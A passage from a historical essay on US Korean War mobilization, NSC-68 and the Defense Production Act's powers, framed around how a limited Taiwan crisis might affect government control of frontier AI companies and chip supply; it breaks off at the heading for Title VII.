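# Korean War mobilization, the defense-industrial powers it left behind, and what a limited Taiwan crisis might do to state control of AI

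## The United States on the eve of the Korean War

The Korean War (1950–1953) was the first large war the United States fought after 1945. American troops made up most of the United Nations force that defended South Korea against North Korea and later China. In the war's first months, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which gave the president wide powers over industry, and President Harry S. Truman approved NSC-68, a plan for a much larger military. Some of the powers the government took on in those months ended by 1953, but others are still in use in December 2026. The Korean case is therefore relevant to whether a crisis over Taiwan, even a contained one, could lead the government to take powers over artificial intelligence companies and keep them.

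A *limited war* is one whose aims, area or means a government deliberately restricts. In Korea, Truman ruled out attacks on Chinese territory and never used atomic weapons. Apart from a few months in late 1950, when he tried to unify the peninsula, he fought only to restore South Korea. "Limited" describes these choices, not the number of deaths. More than 36,000 Americans died, and most estimates put Korean and Chinese deaths in the millions.

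*Mobilization* is the shift of a country's industry, labor and money to military needs. It is partial when the civilian economy keeps running alongside it, as in 1950. Nearly all the officials who ran the Korean effort had lived through World War II, when mobilization was much closer to full, and they borrowed heavily from that experience.

### How Washington ran the Second World War economy

Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the *First War Powers Act, 1941*, which let the president move functions and staff between executive agencies, sign contracts without regard to ordinary contracting law, and censor messages to and from foreign countries. The reorganization and contracting powers lasted for the war and six months after it. A separate title on foreign exchange and foreign-owned property had no end date and applied in wartime or in any national emergency that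 a president declared.

The Second War Powers Act, which the U.S. Congress (1942) passed on 27 March, reached much further into industry. Its third title, which built on a 1940 statute, let the president put defense orders ahead of private and export orders and require companies to accept defense orders and fill them first. If he judged that defense needs would cause a shortage of a material or facility, he could allocate it, deciding who got it, how much, and on what conditions. He could also inspect a company's books and premises and summon witnesses. Willful violators faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A company that broke a private contract to obey one of these orders owed no damages, even if a court later found the order invalid. Congress set most of the act to expire on 31 December 1944 and later extended it.

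President Franklin D. Roosevelt tried several agencies before he found one that could use such powers. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists a War Resources Board that lasted from August to November 1939, an advisory commission in May 1940 and an Office of Production Management in January 1941. A priorities board followed that August. None of these bodies "gave general satisfaction", according to a history of the war program on the online library ibiblio.

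In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board and put Donald Nelson, an executive at the retailer Sears, in charge. On paper, Nelson had general direction of all war procurement and production, and the other board members could only advise him (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). In *Executive Order 9040*, Roosevelt (1942) declared that Nelson's decisions "shall be final".

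What this meant for an industry is clearest in the case of cars. American manufacturers built about 4.7 million of them in 1937. One of Nelson's first orders stopped production, and the last civilian car left the line on 10 February 1942. Over the rest of the war the carmakers turned out more than half of the country's aircraft engines and 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts. (Even so, total consumer spending in the United States rose during the war, which Gropman notes was true of no other combatant.)

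In March and April 1942, Nelson gave away much of his authority almost at once by letting the Army and Navy set priorities and clear their own contracts. A Senate committee under Truman concluded that Nelson could have taken over all military procurement and had caused many of his own difficulties by delegating. Gropman is more forgiving, probably rightly, because the services had always bought their own weapons and would have fought any attempt to stop them. From the fall of 1942, the board used the Controlled Materials Plan to give the armed services bulk shares of key metals to distribute among their contractors. By May 1943, Roosevelt had set up an Office of War Mobilization above the board. The board still grew to 20,000 people, and EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts the output the board directed at $185 billion.

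### How the controls ended

Truman became president in April 1945 and quickly dismantled the system. He abolished the War Production Board with an order under the First War Powers Act itself (Truman Library, *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*). The Civilian Production Administration took over the board's remaining work in November 1945.

About 700 production orders and schedules were in force at the wartime peak. By 27 January 1947, 24 orders and 3 schedules were left, Truman told Congress (Truman Library, 1947). He had lifted all wage and manpower controls, and price ceilings remained only on rent, rice, and sugar and syrups. Seven of the Second War Powers Act's fourteen original substantive titles had expired or become permanent law, and the power to requisition property was among those that had expired. Truman asked Congress to extend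 three titles for another year, mostly to manage world shortages of goods such as grain, tin and rubber. He also asked for authority to allocate materials if he had to declare a new national emergency.

Congress was in a hurry to end wartime controls after the Second World War. It passed two Decontrol Acts in 1947, the first of which said that removing the wartime powers, "except in certain limited instances", was vital to a free economy (notes to the U.S. Code, *Second War Powers Act, 1942*, 2004). When Truman signed the second in July, he acknowledged "the aversion of our people to controls" (statement, Truman Library, 1947). By February 1948, the list of controls had shrunk to tin, antimony, quinine, a few imports, rail transport and priorities for some exports (Truman, *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Extension of Certain Wartime Controls*, 1948).

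One wartime power that survived was the power to inspect and audit war contractors, which dated from 1942. Truman's message of January 1947 described it as permanent law, but Congress kept it alive through a series of extensions and in 1953 tied it to the national emergency that Truman had proclaimed over Korea in December 1950. Nobody ended that emergency for a quarter of a century, so the audit power lasted until early 1979.

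A larger remnant was a set of 36 permanent laws that take effect only in an emergency, many of them from the First World War or earlier. In February 1947 Truman told agencies to stop using these laws by 15 March but advised Congress not to repeal them (Truman Library, 1947), and they remained law but dormant.

The main powers over industry did lapse. In 1950, however, Congress modeled the Defense Production Act on the War Powers Acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). The act's allocation clause repeats the 1942 wording almost exactly.

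### The National Security Resources Board

To prepare the U.S. government for another war, *The National Security Act of 1947* created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency and placed the armed services under a single Secretary of Defense. It also created the National Security Resources Board "to advise the President concerning the coordination of military, industrial, and civilian mobilization".

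Congress authorized the board only to advise, on a list of subjects that included manpower, reserves of critical materials, the likely gap between wartime supply and need, and the relocation of vital industries. Most of the subjects concerned what the government would do after a war had started. The board could not place an order, allocate steel or overrule a department. Nelson had held all of those powers in 1942, at least formally, and had still lost control to the Army and Navy.

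The board's membership made things worse. *Executive Order 9905*, of November 1947, filled it with the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense, Interior, Agriculture, Commerce and Labor, the people it was supposed to coordinate. Then the chairmanship fell vacant. In December 1948, Truman made one of his White House assistants, John R. Steelman, acting chairman, on the understanding that Steelman would return to his regular duties full time once a successor arrived (Truman 1948). W. Stuart Symington, the former Air Force secretary, took over only in April 1950.

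Truman reorganized the board twice in less than a year. The National Archives' *Records of the office of Civil and Defense Mobilization* dates the board's transfer to the Executive Office of the President to August 1949. According to a memorandum at the Truman Library (1950), Truman read the Cabinet a second plan on 5 May 1950, seven weeks before the invasion. This plan sensibly transferred the board's functions from its members to the chairman alone.

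Bell and Crane (2020), in *Korean War Economic Mobilization Is More Relevant to the Current Pandemic...*, write that the board never found a clear mission, never produced any policy papers and never built a working process between agencies, and that people in government considered it a "laughing-stock". The claim about policy papers looks overstated. The board's surviving records fill 437 feet of shelving and include the files of a committee on production controls that met from 1948 to 1950, so its staff evidently did a lot of planning, but nobody else had to act on it. As Congress finished the Defense Production Act in the summer of 1950, *Time* quoted the military correspondent Hanson Baldwin's fear that the mobilization agencies would become "a cluttered and administratively impossible mess".

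### The defense budget ceiling

Mobilization plans also needed funding, and before the war there was little. Truman held annual defense spending to a ceiling of roughly $13 billion to $15 billion. He set it by estimating the government's revenue, subtracting what he expected to spend on everything else, and leaving the remainder to the armed services. For fiscal year 1950, which ran from July 1949 to June 1950, the services first asked for about $30 billion. Bell and Crane put the budget they received at $14.5 billion. For the following year, Truman aimed for about $13 billion.

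His reasons were mainly economic. He wanted a balanced budget and worried about inflation. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb also made a small conventional force look tolerable until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. He did not consider the ceiling low, and in December 1948 he pointed out that defense and international programs together already took almost half of the national budget.

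As a result, companies had few military orders and no reason to keep spare capacity for them. Bell and Crane report that most of the machine tools left over from the Second World War proved too old to make parts for jet engines and guided missiles.

### The war, 1950–1953

- **25 June 1950.** North Korean forces invade South Korea across the 38th parallel, the line that divided the two states.
- **27 June 1950.** Truman commits American air and naval forces to the South. He also sends the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, to stop the Communist government in Beijing from attacking Taiwan and to stop the rival Nationalist government on the island from attacking the mainland. Ground troops for Korea follow within days.
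- **September and October 1950.** American forces land at Inchon, behind the North Korean army, which collapses. United Nations troops cross the 38th parallel and advance toward China.
- **October and November 1950.** China intervenes. Its main offensive, in late November, drives the United Nations forces back into the South, and on 16 December Truman proclaims a national emergency.
- **1951 to 1953.** The front settles near the 38th parallel by the summer of 1951. Truce talks begin that July and drag on for two years while the fighting continues.
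- **27 July 1953.** The two sides sign an armistice. No peace treaty has followed.

Truman's order of 27 June reversed American policy on Taiwan. In January 1950 he had said the United States would not give the Nationalists military aid or get involved in China's civil war. After the invasion of Korea, he put a fleet between the Nationalists and the Communists, and American patrols in the strait continued until 1979, long after the Korean War ended.

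Neither a limited war nor a partial mobilization was inevitable in 1950. Symington argued for large-scale mobilization as soon as the fighting began, but Truman refused, preferring a limited effort alongside price and wage controls. Seven months into the war, Symington was still pressing his case, telling Truman in *Current History of National Planning Policy* that the United States and its allies were already at war with the Soviet Union and were "losing on nearly all fronts". Truman kept the war limited but rearmed beyond what Korea alone required.

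### Frontier AI, compute and Taiwan

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In December 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI behind them. They depend on *compute*, the chips and data centers used to train and run models. A single large data center can hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips and Google designs its own, but both rely chiefly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan. Very few companies can make such chips, and a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. It also needs experienced engineers and specialized suppliers, which TSMC has spent decades gathering in Taiwan. TSMC now makes some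 advanced chips in Arizona, but far fewer than in Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan would leave existing data centers running but cut off most of the new chips that AI developers need to expand.

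## NSC-68 and the decision to rearm for more than Korea

NSC-68, a secret report to the National Security Council, reached Truman eleven weeks before the Korean War began. It called for a rapid build-up of American and allied forces against the Soviet Union. Truman did not approve it in April 1950, but by December he had approved it and moved the build-up's deadline forward by two years, while keeping the war in Korea limited.

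### Who wrote NSC-68

NSC-68 grew out of the decision on the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue, and the same day he told the secretaries of State and Defense to reexamine American objectives and war plans, given what the Soviet Union could now build. In *NSC-68*, an annotated collection of the documents, Drew (1994) attributes most of the drafting to the State Department's Policy Planning Staff under Paul Nitze, with some help from the Defense Department. The group first met on 8 February and had a draft in circulation by 23 February.

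Nitze's main obstacle was the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, who had promised Truman that he would hold the military budget to $13 billion. Johnson suspected the State Department and the armed services of conspiring to make him break that promise. He ordered all contacts between them to go through his office, and in March he refused to sit through a briefing on the draft. Military officers were cautious about spending too. In a 1993 lecture, Nitze recalled that they first wanted a few more air groups, a couple of divisions and some ships, and that an increase of more than $5 billion was "beyond their imaginations". Johnson eventually signed the report because Secretary of State Dean Acheson, the three service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already endorsed it.

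George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, two of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union, never accepted the main premise of NSC-68. Kennan, who had proposed containing Soviet power, and Bohlen both thought early drafts exaggerated Moscow's wish to expand. Bohlen argued that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about holding Eastern Europe, and only after that about spreading communism. Nitze changed some of the wording but satisfied neither of them.

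There is also some doubt about whether the drafters were analyzing the threat or selling a policy. Acheson later wrote that he had wanted to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". Nitze disagreed in 1993, saying that the drafters had simply tried to give the president a thorough assessment. The minutes from 1950 fit Acheson's account better. In March of that year Nitze told his colleagues they needed "a gospel which lends itself to preaching", and the group looked for prominent outsiders who could put the argument into short "Hemingway sentences" for speeches. (The text itself stayed secret until 1975.)

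### The Soviet threat and the four courses of action

NSC-68 said the Kremlin's "fundamental design" was to keep absolute power at home and in the countries it already controlled, then to dominate Europe and Asia. It also said that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". By that reasoning, an attack on a small country of little material value to the United States could justify a worldwide response.

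The most specific evidence in NSC-68 concerned atomic bombs. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 of them by mid-1950, 45 to 90 by mid-1952 and 200 by mid-1954. NSC-68 suggested that 40 to 60 percent of the bombs sent would hit their targets, so 200 bombs would mean about 100 hits, enough to "seriously damage this country". It called the date when the Soviet stockpile reached 200 bombs a "critical date".

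Nitze explained that 1954 mattered in NSC-68 because by then, if the United States did nothing more, the Soviet Union could do enough damage to deter the United States from using atomic weapons first. NSC-68 did not predict a war that year, and it does not contain the phrase "year of maximum danger", which later writers often attach to it. The drafters also worked from a badly wrong estimate that the Soviet Union had 175 combat-ready divisions. Analysts later found that only a third were at full strength and that another third were little more than skeletons.

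NSC-68's claims about the economy were better supported. It put American output in 1949 at $250 billion and Soviet output at $65 billion. The Soviet Union spent almost 14 percent of its output on the military, about twice the American share. NSC-68 estimated that in an emergency the United States could put half of its output into defense, foreign aid and investment, as it had in the Second World War. But the country was short of forces that were ready to fight. Without them, Washington could answer a small Soviet advance only with general war or not at all, so part of the case for rearming was that it would make limited wars possible.

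NSC-68 compares four courses of action:

- **Continuing current programs.** The drafters expected this to end in gradual withdrawal under Soviet pressure.
- **Isolation.** This would let the Soviet Union dominate most of Europe and Asia, and the United States would then face it alone.
- **War.** An atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.
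- **A rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength.** The drafters recommended this course.

Continuing current policy was the only serious alternative to the build-up NSC-68 proposed, since it was Defense Secretary Louis Johnson's policy and, in April 1950, still Truman's. The build-up meant more spending on American forces and military aid, higher taxes and cuts to other federal programs. It also included a *mobilization base*, meaning spare factories, tools and materials that would let output rise fast in a later, larger war.

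NSC-68 included no cost estimates. Acheson had ordered them left out so that the government would settle its policy before arguing about money. Nitze privately expected military spending of about $40 billion a year for four or five years, roughly three times the existing budget. He checked the figure with Leon Keyserling, the acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, and they agreed that the economy could support this spending if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. Nitze was therefore counting on economic controls before officials in Washington expected a war in Korea.

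### From hesitation to approval

Truman received the report on 7 April 1950. Five days later, without endorsing it, he sent it to the National Security Council and asked for a clearer account of the programs and their probable cost. He wanted no publicity, and he told the council not to delay existing programs while it studied new ones. Truman attended only 12 of the council's 51 meetings before the Korean War, preferring to decide matters with a few advisers. A committee began estimating costs on 2 May and aimed to finish by 1 August. Participants later described considerable opposition to the sums involved.

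The North Korean invasion weakened that opposition. On 19 July Truman asked Congress to pay for the war and to start a wider build-up. The committee missed its deadline but delivered its estimates, NSC-68/1, on 21 September. They rose from $35.3 billion for fiscal 1951 to $63.4 billion by 1953, including the armed forces, foreign aid, stockpiles and civil defense. The council's staff wrote that the end of the Korean operation would "not appreciably affect these estimates".

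On 30 September Truman approved NSC-68's conclusions as policy for the next four or five years, but he put off a decision on the costs. By then the landing at Inchon had broken the North Korean army, and George Marshall had replaced Johnson at the Defense Department. Truman thus committed himself to general rearmament when the war looked almost won, which suggests that he wanted forces for more than Korea.

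China's offensive in late November led the administration to expand and speed up the buildup. Truman asked Congress for another $16.8 billion for the Defense Department, and Marshall and the Joint Chiefs moved the deadline for the 1954 force targets forward to 30 June 1952. On 14 December Truman approved the revised program, NSC-68/4, as a "working guide" and ordered a further review to make it larger and faster. He had held the plan back in April because it lacked a cost estimate, but he approved it in December even though the Defense Department had still not worked out the cost of its part, which was the most expensive.

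The new program called for 3.2 million people in uniform by mid-1952. Its planners assumed the fighting in Korea would end by June 1951, so they did not design these forces around a long war there. They also wanted a mobilization base that would allow "a very rapid expansion to full mobilization". They planned military aid mainly for Western Europe, but also listed Taiwan, then usually called Formosa, as a recipient.

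Keyserling's December memorandum on the economic effects shows that the planners expected a much smaller mobilization than in the Second World War. He expected national security spending to peak at an annual rate of about $70 billion, or 25 percent of national output, down from 42 percent at the wartime peak. Military production would take at most a fifth of the steel supply, compared with more than half in the earlier war. The country would have to cut production of cars and other metal consumer goods by 60 percent or more and housing by over a third, but total personal consumption would stay within 10 percent of its 1950 level.

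Keyserling nonetheless saw "no doubt" that the government would soon have to allocate basic materials throughout the economy, and he also expected widespread wage and price controls. Little of the pressure on materials came from the fighting in Korea. One source was the stockpile, a reserve of materials for a five-year war. Meeting its target for manganese, which steelmakers need, would have required a severe cut in current steel production. Meeting the copper target by mid-1952 would have ruled out any industrial expansion at home.

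### What the build-up cost

The table below shows the change by fiscal year. Fiscal 1950 ended five days after the invasion, so it serves as a nearly pure prewar baseline. An appropriation lets the government sign contracts, while an outlay is money it has paid.

| Fiscal year | Military appropriations ($ billion) | Defense outlays ($ billion) | Defense outlays, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 14.5 | 13.7 | about 5% |
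| 1951 | 48.2 | 23.6 | about 7% |
| 1952 | 60.7 (requested) | 46.1 | about 13% |
| 1953 | under 50 | 52.8 | about 14% |
| 1954 | under 35 | 49.3 | about 13% |

The outlays come from an official series, govinfo's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1997, Historical Tables*. The series combines defense with international programs when it gives shares of GDP, which are 6.7, 8.5, 14.0, 14.7 and 13.5 percent. The last column of the table removes the international part, using the series' dollar totals for the same category.

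Congress voted the money much faster than the Pentagon could spend it. In April 1951, Truman reported that Congress had approved or was considering $47.6 billion for that fiscal year, but he expected military spending to reach only $19.4 billion by the end of it. Factories needed time to retool and then to build the tanks and aircraft, so outlays peaked in fiscal 1953, after appropriations had started to fall.

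The jump is even more abrupt when adjusted for inflation and counted by calendar year. According to FRED's *Real Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, real defense spending fell 0.7 percent in 1950, then rose 87 percent in 1951 and 31 percent in 1952. It fell 13 percent in 1954, the first full year after the armistice, but was still more than twice its 1950 level.

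The budget tables do not divide spending by theater, so it is harder to say how much of this paid for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service has put the war's military cost at about $30 billion in the dollars of the time. Defense outlays for fiscal 1951 to 1953 totaled roughly $122 billion, about $81 billion more than three years at the 1950 level. By these figures, the war accounts for a bit under 40 percent of the increase. The split is rough because a tank ordered for Korea could end up in Germany, and the Army would have trained some of the same soldiers without the war.

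The remaining $50 billion or so went to a much broader program:

- **Europe.** Truman sent four more Army divisions there in 1951, and the North Atlantic allies set up a joint command under General Dwight D. Eisenhower. In December 1950 the planners penciled in $42 billion for foreign military and economic aid over five years, more than the Korean War itself cost.
- **Nuclear weapons.** The Atomic Energy Commission began building large new plants, including Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky, to make material for bombs. None of it was of any use in Korea.
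- **Plant and materials.** The December plan set aside $4.6 billion for the stockpile over four years. Spending on factories and tools is hard to isolate because much of it was inside weapons contracts or came from private companies.

The spending matches the purpose Truman gave at the time. In the same April 1951 letter (Truman Library, 1951), he described the expansion as a way to prevent a global war and, if one came, to "strike back decisively at the center of the enemy's power".

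### Did Korea cause the build-up?

Historians agree that the war preceded the spending increase, but they disagree about whether it was the cause. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Impact of the Korean War on the Cold War* (1980) that without Korea the United States would probably have kept its defense budgets low. Before the war it had large commitments and small forces, and he saw no other impending event that would have forced it to close the gap. Acheson similarly doubted in his memoirs that the government could have done nearly as much if North Korea had not attacked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* also describes NSC-68 as apparently headed for "the dustbin of history" until events abroad saved it.

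Other historians put more weight on the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Melvyn Leffler, in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), argued that American officials had sought dominance over the Soviet Union since the 1940s and that NSC-68 mostly restated their goals. The Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China, both in 1949, had already alarmed them. On 5 January 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, the National Security Council ordered a report comparing American commitments with American military power. Truman himself ordered a review later that month.

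The record from April to June 1950 partly supports this second group. All the senior officials responsible for defense, including Johnson, had endorsed NSC-68, and agencies were drawing up five-year programs when the war began. Nitze and Keyserling had already discussed a $40 billion budget. Nitze also pointed out that NSC-68 reaffirmed the goals of NSC 20/4, a 1948 policy paper that Kennan had largely shaped.

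But the 1948 paper also counts against this view, because agreement on goals had not led to more defense spending. Truman approved the paper's conclusions that November. A week later Secretary of Defense James Forrestal used them to justify a request for a $16.9 billion budget, which Truman rejected. In the spring of 1950 Truman seemed ready to refuse again. At a news conference on 4 May, a month after receiving NSC-68, he said the next defense budget would be smaller than the current one.

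Without Korea, the most likely outcome is therefore a modest increase, perhaps within the $5 billion that Nitze's military colleagues could imagine. The Soviet bomb and the review would have made a flat budget hard to defend for long, but it is much less likely that Truman would have asked for three or four times his old ceiling in peacetime, or that Congress would have agreed. The war explains the size of the actual increase, most of which went to purposes other than Korea because of NSC-68. China's intervention probably mattered as much as the invasion, since the $16.8 billion request and the 1952 deadline both came after it.

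NSC-68 had acknowledged this difficulty. Its section on preventive war addressed the claim that free countries could not mobilize their resources against the Soviet Union "except under the crisis of war". The paper rejected preventive war but conceded that this claim was "a powerful argument in the light of history".

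## The powers in the Defense Production Act, title by title

Truman asked Congress for power over the economy on 19 July 1950, in the same message that began the wider build-up, and signed the Defense Production Act 51 days later. He had wanted ways to speed up defense production without causing inflation. Congress gave him most of these and added control over prices and wages, which he had decided not to ask for.

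### How Congress made the law

In his message, published by the Truman Library (1950), Truman explained that he could not just buy what he needed, because steel mills had been running at capacity before the invasion and still could not meet demand, and military orders were about to grow faster than total output. He wanted authority to put defense orders first, allocate materials, stop hoarding, requisition supplies, lend to producers and restrain credit. He relied mainly on higher taxes to hold down inflation, and said he would ask for price control and rationing only if prices rose sharply.

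Bernard Baruch, who had headed the War Industries Board in the First World War, told a Senate committee that this was far too little. He argued that priorities without price ceilings were "an invitation to inflation", because the government would take what it needed and the public would bid up the price of whatever was left. He wanted a ceiling on all prices, wages and rents at once. *Time* reported that the House Banking and Currency Committee rejected a bill along these lines, 10 to 9. Much of the bill's support came from Republicans, though others in the party, including Senator Robert Taft, thought even Truman's program went too far.

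On 1 August, Truman told the chairmen of the two banking committees that he had left price controls out of his proposals because debating them might have "dangerously delayed" the rest. In the letter, also at the Truman Library (1950), he accepted stand-by controls, which he could leave unused until he needed them. But Congress would have to add them to his own proposals without slowing the bill, avoid any rigid formula, and leave open who would run them.

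Congress granted the powers but little of this flexibility. Southern Democrats and Republicans dominated the House debate, according to *Time*. By 18 August the House had passed its bill, and Truman was complaining about the Senate's version in a letter to the vice president (Truman Library, 1950). He wrote that both chambers had dropped his proposed controls on commodity speculation and on credit for existing houses, and that senators were adding favors for particular industries. Some of the senators' amendments copied those Congress had used in 1945 and 1946 to wind down price control. Both chambers passed the final bill on 1 September, according to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, and Truman signed it a week later.

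The president could use most of the act's powers over industry if he judged an action necessary or appropriate for national defense. The act did not require a declared war or a national emergency, and Truman proclaimed no emergency until December. The historian Paul Pierpaoli, quoted by the journalist Erin Blakemore, considers the act less sweeping than the powers of the Second World War but still "an unprecedented foray into government planning and control" without a declared war. Congress had let Roosevelt put defense orders first in 1940, also before a declaration of war, so the 1950 act was new in the range of powers it granted.

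U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) has seven titles:

| Title | Power | Who had to obey | Maximum criminal penalty | Original end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | Suppliers and holders of materials or facilities | $10,000 and one year in prison | 30 June 1952 |
| II | Requisition | Owners of needed property | None in the title | 30 June 1952 |
| III | Loans, guarantees and purchases | Nobody | None in the title | 30 June 1952 |
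| IV | Price and wage controls | Sellers, business buyers, employers, employees | $10,000 and one year in prison | 30 June 1951 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Nobody | None in the title | 30 June 1951 |
| VI | Credit controls | Lenders and sellers on credit | $5,000 and one year in prison | 30 June 1951 |
| VII | General provisions | Anyone with information the government needed | $1,000 and one year in prison, for withholding information | 30 June 1952 |

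Four titles ran until 1952, but after 30 June 1951 the government could use them only as far as necessary to carry out defense contracts it had already signed. Congress could also end the whole act, or any section of it, at any time by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. Bell writes that the act required annual renewal, which is roughly how these dates worked in practice.

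### Title I: priorities and allocations

A *priority rating* changes which work a company does first. Under section 101, the president could require any person he found capable of filling a defense order to accept it and fill it before other orders. The section exempted contracts of employment, so he could not use it to make someone take a job.

The buyer paid the supplier as in any other sale. The supplier could not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or offer worse terms. As under the 1942 act, a civilian customer whose order had to wait could not collect damages from the supplier, and Title I offered that customer no compensation.

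*Allocation* governs quantity. As in 1942, the president could divide up materials and facilities, and this power was also the legal basis for rationing consumer goods. Congress defined "materials" to include components, "technical information, and processes", which affects how far the act reaches an AI developer today. Farms, churches and private homes did not count as facilities. The 1950 clause did not mention services, but the current federal definition of allocation, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, does.

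Title I also banned hoarding. Once the president published a list of scarce materials, nobody could store more of them than they reasonably needed for business or home use, or stock up to resell above the market price.

### A rated order for a tank

In the summer of 1950 the Army told General Motors' Cadillac division to get ready to build tanks in a Cleveland plant that had stood idle since the Second World War, according to Time's *Marching Orders*. The rest of this example uses invented quantities and civilian customers to show how a priority rating would pass from Cadillac to its suppliers.

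1. **The tank maker.** The Army places a rated order with Cadillac for 100 tanks. Cadillac must accept it. If a bus company has booked assembly work in the same plant, the buses now wait.
2. **The engine maker.** Cadillac orders 100 engines and passes the Army's rating on with the order. The engine maker can build 60 a month and has promised the next 60 to a maker of road graders. It builds 60 tank engines in the first month and 40 in the second. The road-grader company gets 20 engines in the second month and the other 40 in the third.
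3. **The steel mill.** The engine maker orders 300 tons of steel under the same rating. The mill has promised all 1,000 tons of next month's output to a refrigerator company. It ships 300 tons to the engine maker and 700 to the refrigerator company, which waits another month for the rest.

The Army deals only with Cadillac and may never learn which mill supplies the steel. Section 101 did not describe this chain, so agencies had to work it out in regulations. The National Production Authority, a new agency in the Commerce Department, published its first basic rules for the priorities system in the Federal Register (1950) on 3 October. Under the current rules, as reproduced by Lexaris, a company can put a rating on a purchase only if it has received a rated order or has other official permission.

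Current rules also have two ratings, DO and DX. According to the American chipmaker SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones. A supplier fills orders with equal ratings in the sequence they arrive.

Ratings are much less useful when defense orders alone exceed what a supplier can make. If the mill has equally rated orders for 1,500 tons in a month when it can produce 1,000, 500 tons of defense steel will be late whichever order it fills first. The government can give some orders a higher rating, but if it does this often, the higher-rated orders will soon exceed the mill's capacity too. It then has to allocate the steel by giving each program a share, as the War Production Board did from late 1942.

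### Title II: requisition

Title I required companies to work for the government but let them keep their property. Title II let the government take property or take over its use. This power covered equipment and supplies, and the materials and factories needed to make, service or run them.

The president first had to find that national defense needed the property. The need had to be too urgent to allow delay or the use of another source of supply, and the government had to have exhausted every other way of getting use of the property on fair and reasonable terms. Title I had no such tests.

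The owner was entitled to just compensation, based on the property's value when the government took it. An owner who thought the president's figure too low received 75 percent of it promptly and had three years to sue for more. When the government no longer needed a building or a piece of land, the former owner could buy it back at fair value. If the owner and the government could not agree on the value, three appraisers would set it. The government had to offer machinery back to its former owners only where this was practical.

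Title II had no fine or prison term of its own. If an owner refused to hand over property, the government could ask a court for an order under Title VII.

### Title III: loans and purchases to expand capacity

The government used Titles I and II to move existing goods and factories from civilian to military use. Title III was meant to create new ones through funding rather than orders.

Title III's simplest tool was the loan guarantee. Under the procedure in the Federal Register, a bank reluctant to lend to a small company that made parts for the Army could apply to its district's Federal Reserve Bank. An officer of the Army or another of the seven approved agencies then decided whether the work was necessary for a defense contract. If it was, the agency could promise to cover some or all of the bank's losses on the loan. The Federal Reserve took the procedure largely from its Second World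 War loan programs.

The government could also lend directly to companies for larger factories, new technical processes or mines, but only if they could not borrow elsewhere on reasonable terms. It could commit to buying metals and other raw materials before they were produced, which guaranteed mining companies a customer. It could pay above the market price if there was no cheaper way to increase the supply, or if it needed to secure materials from overseas. It could also install its own machines in private factories.

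Congress allowed up to $600 million in borrowing from the Treasury at any one time and up to $1.4 billion in appropriations for these loans and purchases. The $2 billion total was about 4 percent of the military appropriations for fiscal 1951. Each agency paid for its guarantees out of its own funds, so Title III could support far more lending than the $2 billion alone would allow.

### Title IV: price and wage controls

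Title IV let the president set maximum prices and limit wages. A company that disliked the ceiling price could refuse to sell, unless the government used Title I to order it to deliver the goods.

The president was supposed to try voluntary agreements before imposing controls. To cap the price of a single product, he had to make five findings. One was that its price had risen, or threatened to rise, unreasonably above its level between 24 May and 24 June 1950, the month before the invasion. If he capped the price, he also had to control wages in the industry that made the product. Once price ceilings covered a substantial part of retail sales and affected the cost of living, he had to extend controls to prices and wages generally.

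Truman disliked these automatic steps. In a broadcast on 9 September (Truman Library, 1950), he said he would not impose ceilings yet and warned that the law might make him "resort to general controls before they are really necessary". *Time* explained that he objected to the link between wage and price controls, and suggested that stronger action would probably wait until after the November elections.

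The final text includes the special treatment that Truman had complained about in August. Price ceilings could not apply to rents, professional fees, insurance rates, newspapers, films or broadcasting. The government could not set a ceiling on a farm product below the highest of several benchmarks, including the top price farmers had received for it in the month before the invasion. A separate section covers government contracts for processed chickens and turkeys.

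The price controls were enforced fairly strictly. Shoppers could sue a seller for up to three times the overcharge, within limits. A business that objected to a price rule had to protest to the government before it could go to a special Emergency Court of Appeals, which could not suspend the rule while it heard the case.

### Titles V and VI: labor disputes and credit

Title V, which covered labor disputes, was the weakest part of the act. It let the president invite employers and unions to voluntary conferences and carry out whatever they agreed, as long as it was consistent with existing labor law. It gave him no other power if the talks failed, which mattered in the steel dispute of 1952. The Congressional Research Service writes that the act let the president force the settlement of some labor disputes, but the act's text does not support this.

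Title VI let the government limit borrowing, because people who buy cars, refrigerators and houses on easy credit push up prices and use steel that the armed forces need. The Federal Reserve could set terms for consumer loans, such as a minimum down payment or a maximum time to repay. The president had similar power over credit for new buildings on which work had not started by noon on 3 August 1950. The rules applied to lenders and sellers, and affected borrowers only indirectly.

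Some of these rules were very detailed. In the Federal Register of 3 October, the Federal Reserve ruled that its limits did not apply to an installment loan for building a detached garage next to an existing house, but did apply to a loan for repairing that garage later. A garage connected to the house by an enclosed passageway did not count as detached.

### Title VII: information, antitrust and executives

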